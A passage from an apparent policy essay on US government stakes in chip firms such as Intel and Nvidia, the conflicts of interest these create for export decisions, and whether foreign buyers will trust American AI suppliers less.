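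The Commerce Department, which made the Intel agreement, now also decides whether to promote packages from Intel's competitors. It has so far shown no sign of using the programme to protect its investment, since AMD, one of Intel's main rivals, leads more packages than any other company. The Intel stake came without a board seat, and supporters can fairly argue that taxpayers who fund a company should share in its profits.

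A charge on sales can create a more direct incentive than shares do. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips to China on condition that it pay the government 25 per cent of the sales. On $1 billion of sales, the government would collect $250 million. If it instead owned a tenth of the company and the chips made $600 million in profit, the government's share would be $60 million. Sales to China are outside the export programme, but BIS decides licences for both.

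These sums are small next to the federal budget, and I doubt the money itself would sway many officials. The political incentive is probably stronger. A president who has announced an investment, or tied economic growth to one company, will not want that company fined or its sales blocked. Trump influenced Nvidia's choice of chief executive without needing a shareholder's vote.

A president's own investments are a separate problem, because the gains go to him rather than the Treasury. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, said no president "who has invested in a private company" should take part in its board's decisions.

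### Will foreign buyers trust it less?

Foreign governments already have reason to worry about depending on American technology. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the story alarmed European governments that rely on the company. An official list of American champions could strengthen the impression that the companies on it act for the US government.

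The Nvidia affair may do more damage than the list. Trump helped decide who runs the company, and said he had discussed Huang with China's president, Xi Jinping. A government choosing Nvidia's chips for a national data centre could reasonably conclude that the company's affairs are partly a matter of American foreign policy.

Chinese suppliers face at least as much suspicion. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and several Western countries have kept Huawei out of their 5G networks. The objection may therefore do little harm to an American consortium competing with Huawei. It matters more when a buyer could instead run an open model on its own machines or hire a local company that can do most of the job.

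Government backing can also make a supplier more attractive, since a buyer that fears losing access to American chips may feel safer with a company Washington supports. But an ambassador's assurance doesn't bind BIS or the next president, so such a buyer would do better with a written commitment like Qatar's.
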